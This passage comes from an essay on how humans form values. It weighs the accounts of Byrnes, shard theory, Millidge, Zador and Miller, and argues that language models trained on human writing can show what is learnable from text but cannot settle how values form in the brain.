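Another writer replied that people sometimes act out predictions too. Police officers under extreme stress have shot suspects who had already surrendered, apparently because they were acting out a scenario they had fixed in their minds. Similarly, a woman who stops thinking of herself as lazy may come to expect different behaviour from herself, and then behave differently. The police example shows that expectation can drive action without desire, but firing by mistake doesn't make an officer value the shooting. The second example is more relevant to values, because people may grow into the character they expect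 themselves to have. Byrnes answered that he was comparing whole systems, and that it matters little whether some part of the brain resembles a language model.

### What models can reveal about formation

A language model learns about value formation only through its training text. If F is the process by which people form values, T is the text they write and M is a model trained on T, then

I(F; M) ≤ I(F; T)

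where I is the number of bits that one thing reveals about another. The text does reveal something. People write memoirs about losing their faith and letters about learning to love a stepchild, and a model can summarise thousands of these. But they are the writers' own accounts, and nobody can observe his own hypothalamus. Suppose people would have written the same things about cruelty whether Byrnes, Pope and Turner, or Millidge had the right account of how they came to hate it. A model that predicts those sentences then can't favour any of the three.

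Experiments on models can still show what is learnable from text. The accounts given by Byrnes, Turner, Wentworth and Millidge all require experience to contain much of the content of human values, and we know from language models that adult writing does. This is evidence against the view that a learner can't have the concept of cruelty without inheriting it. It isn't evidence against Zador's or Miller's claims, which are about inherited behaviour and motives, not what can be learned from text.

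Millidge's account gains the most support, because it predicts that learning to predict language is enough to produce well-organised value concepts. But a base model has no innate drives, so it can't test the account's most distinctive claim, that such concepts guide people's actions with only loose ties to those drives. Evidence from base models also can't settle the choice between Byrnes and shard theory. Shard theory took much of its picture of the brain from Byrnes and added an account of how rewards turn into habits of thought, a process that a model trained only to predict text never went through.
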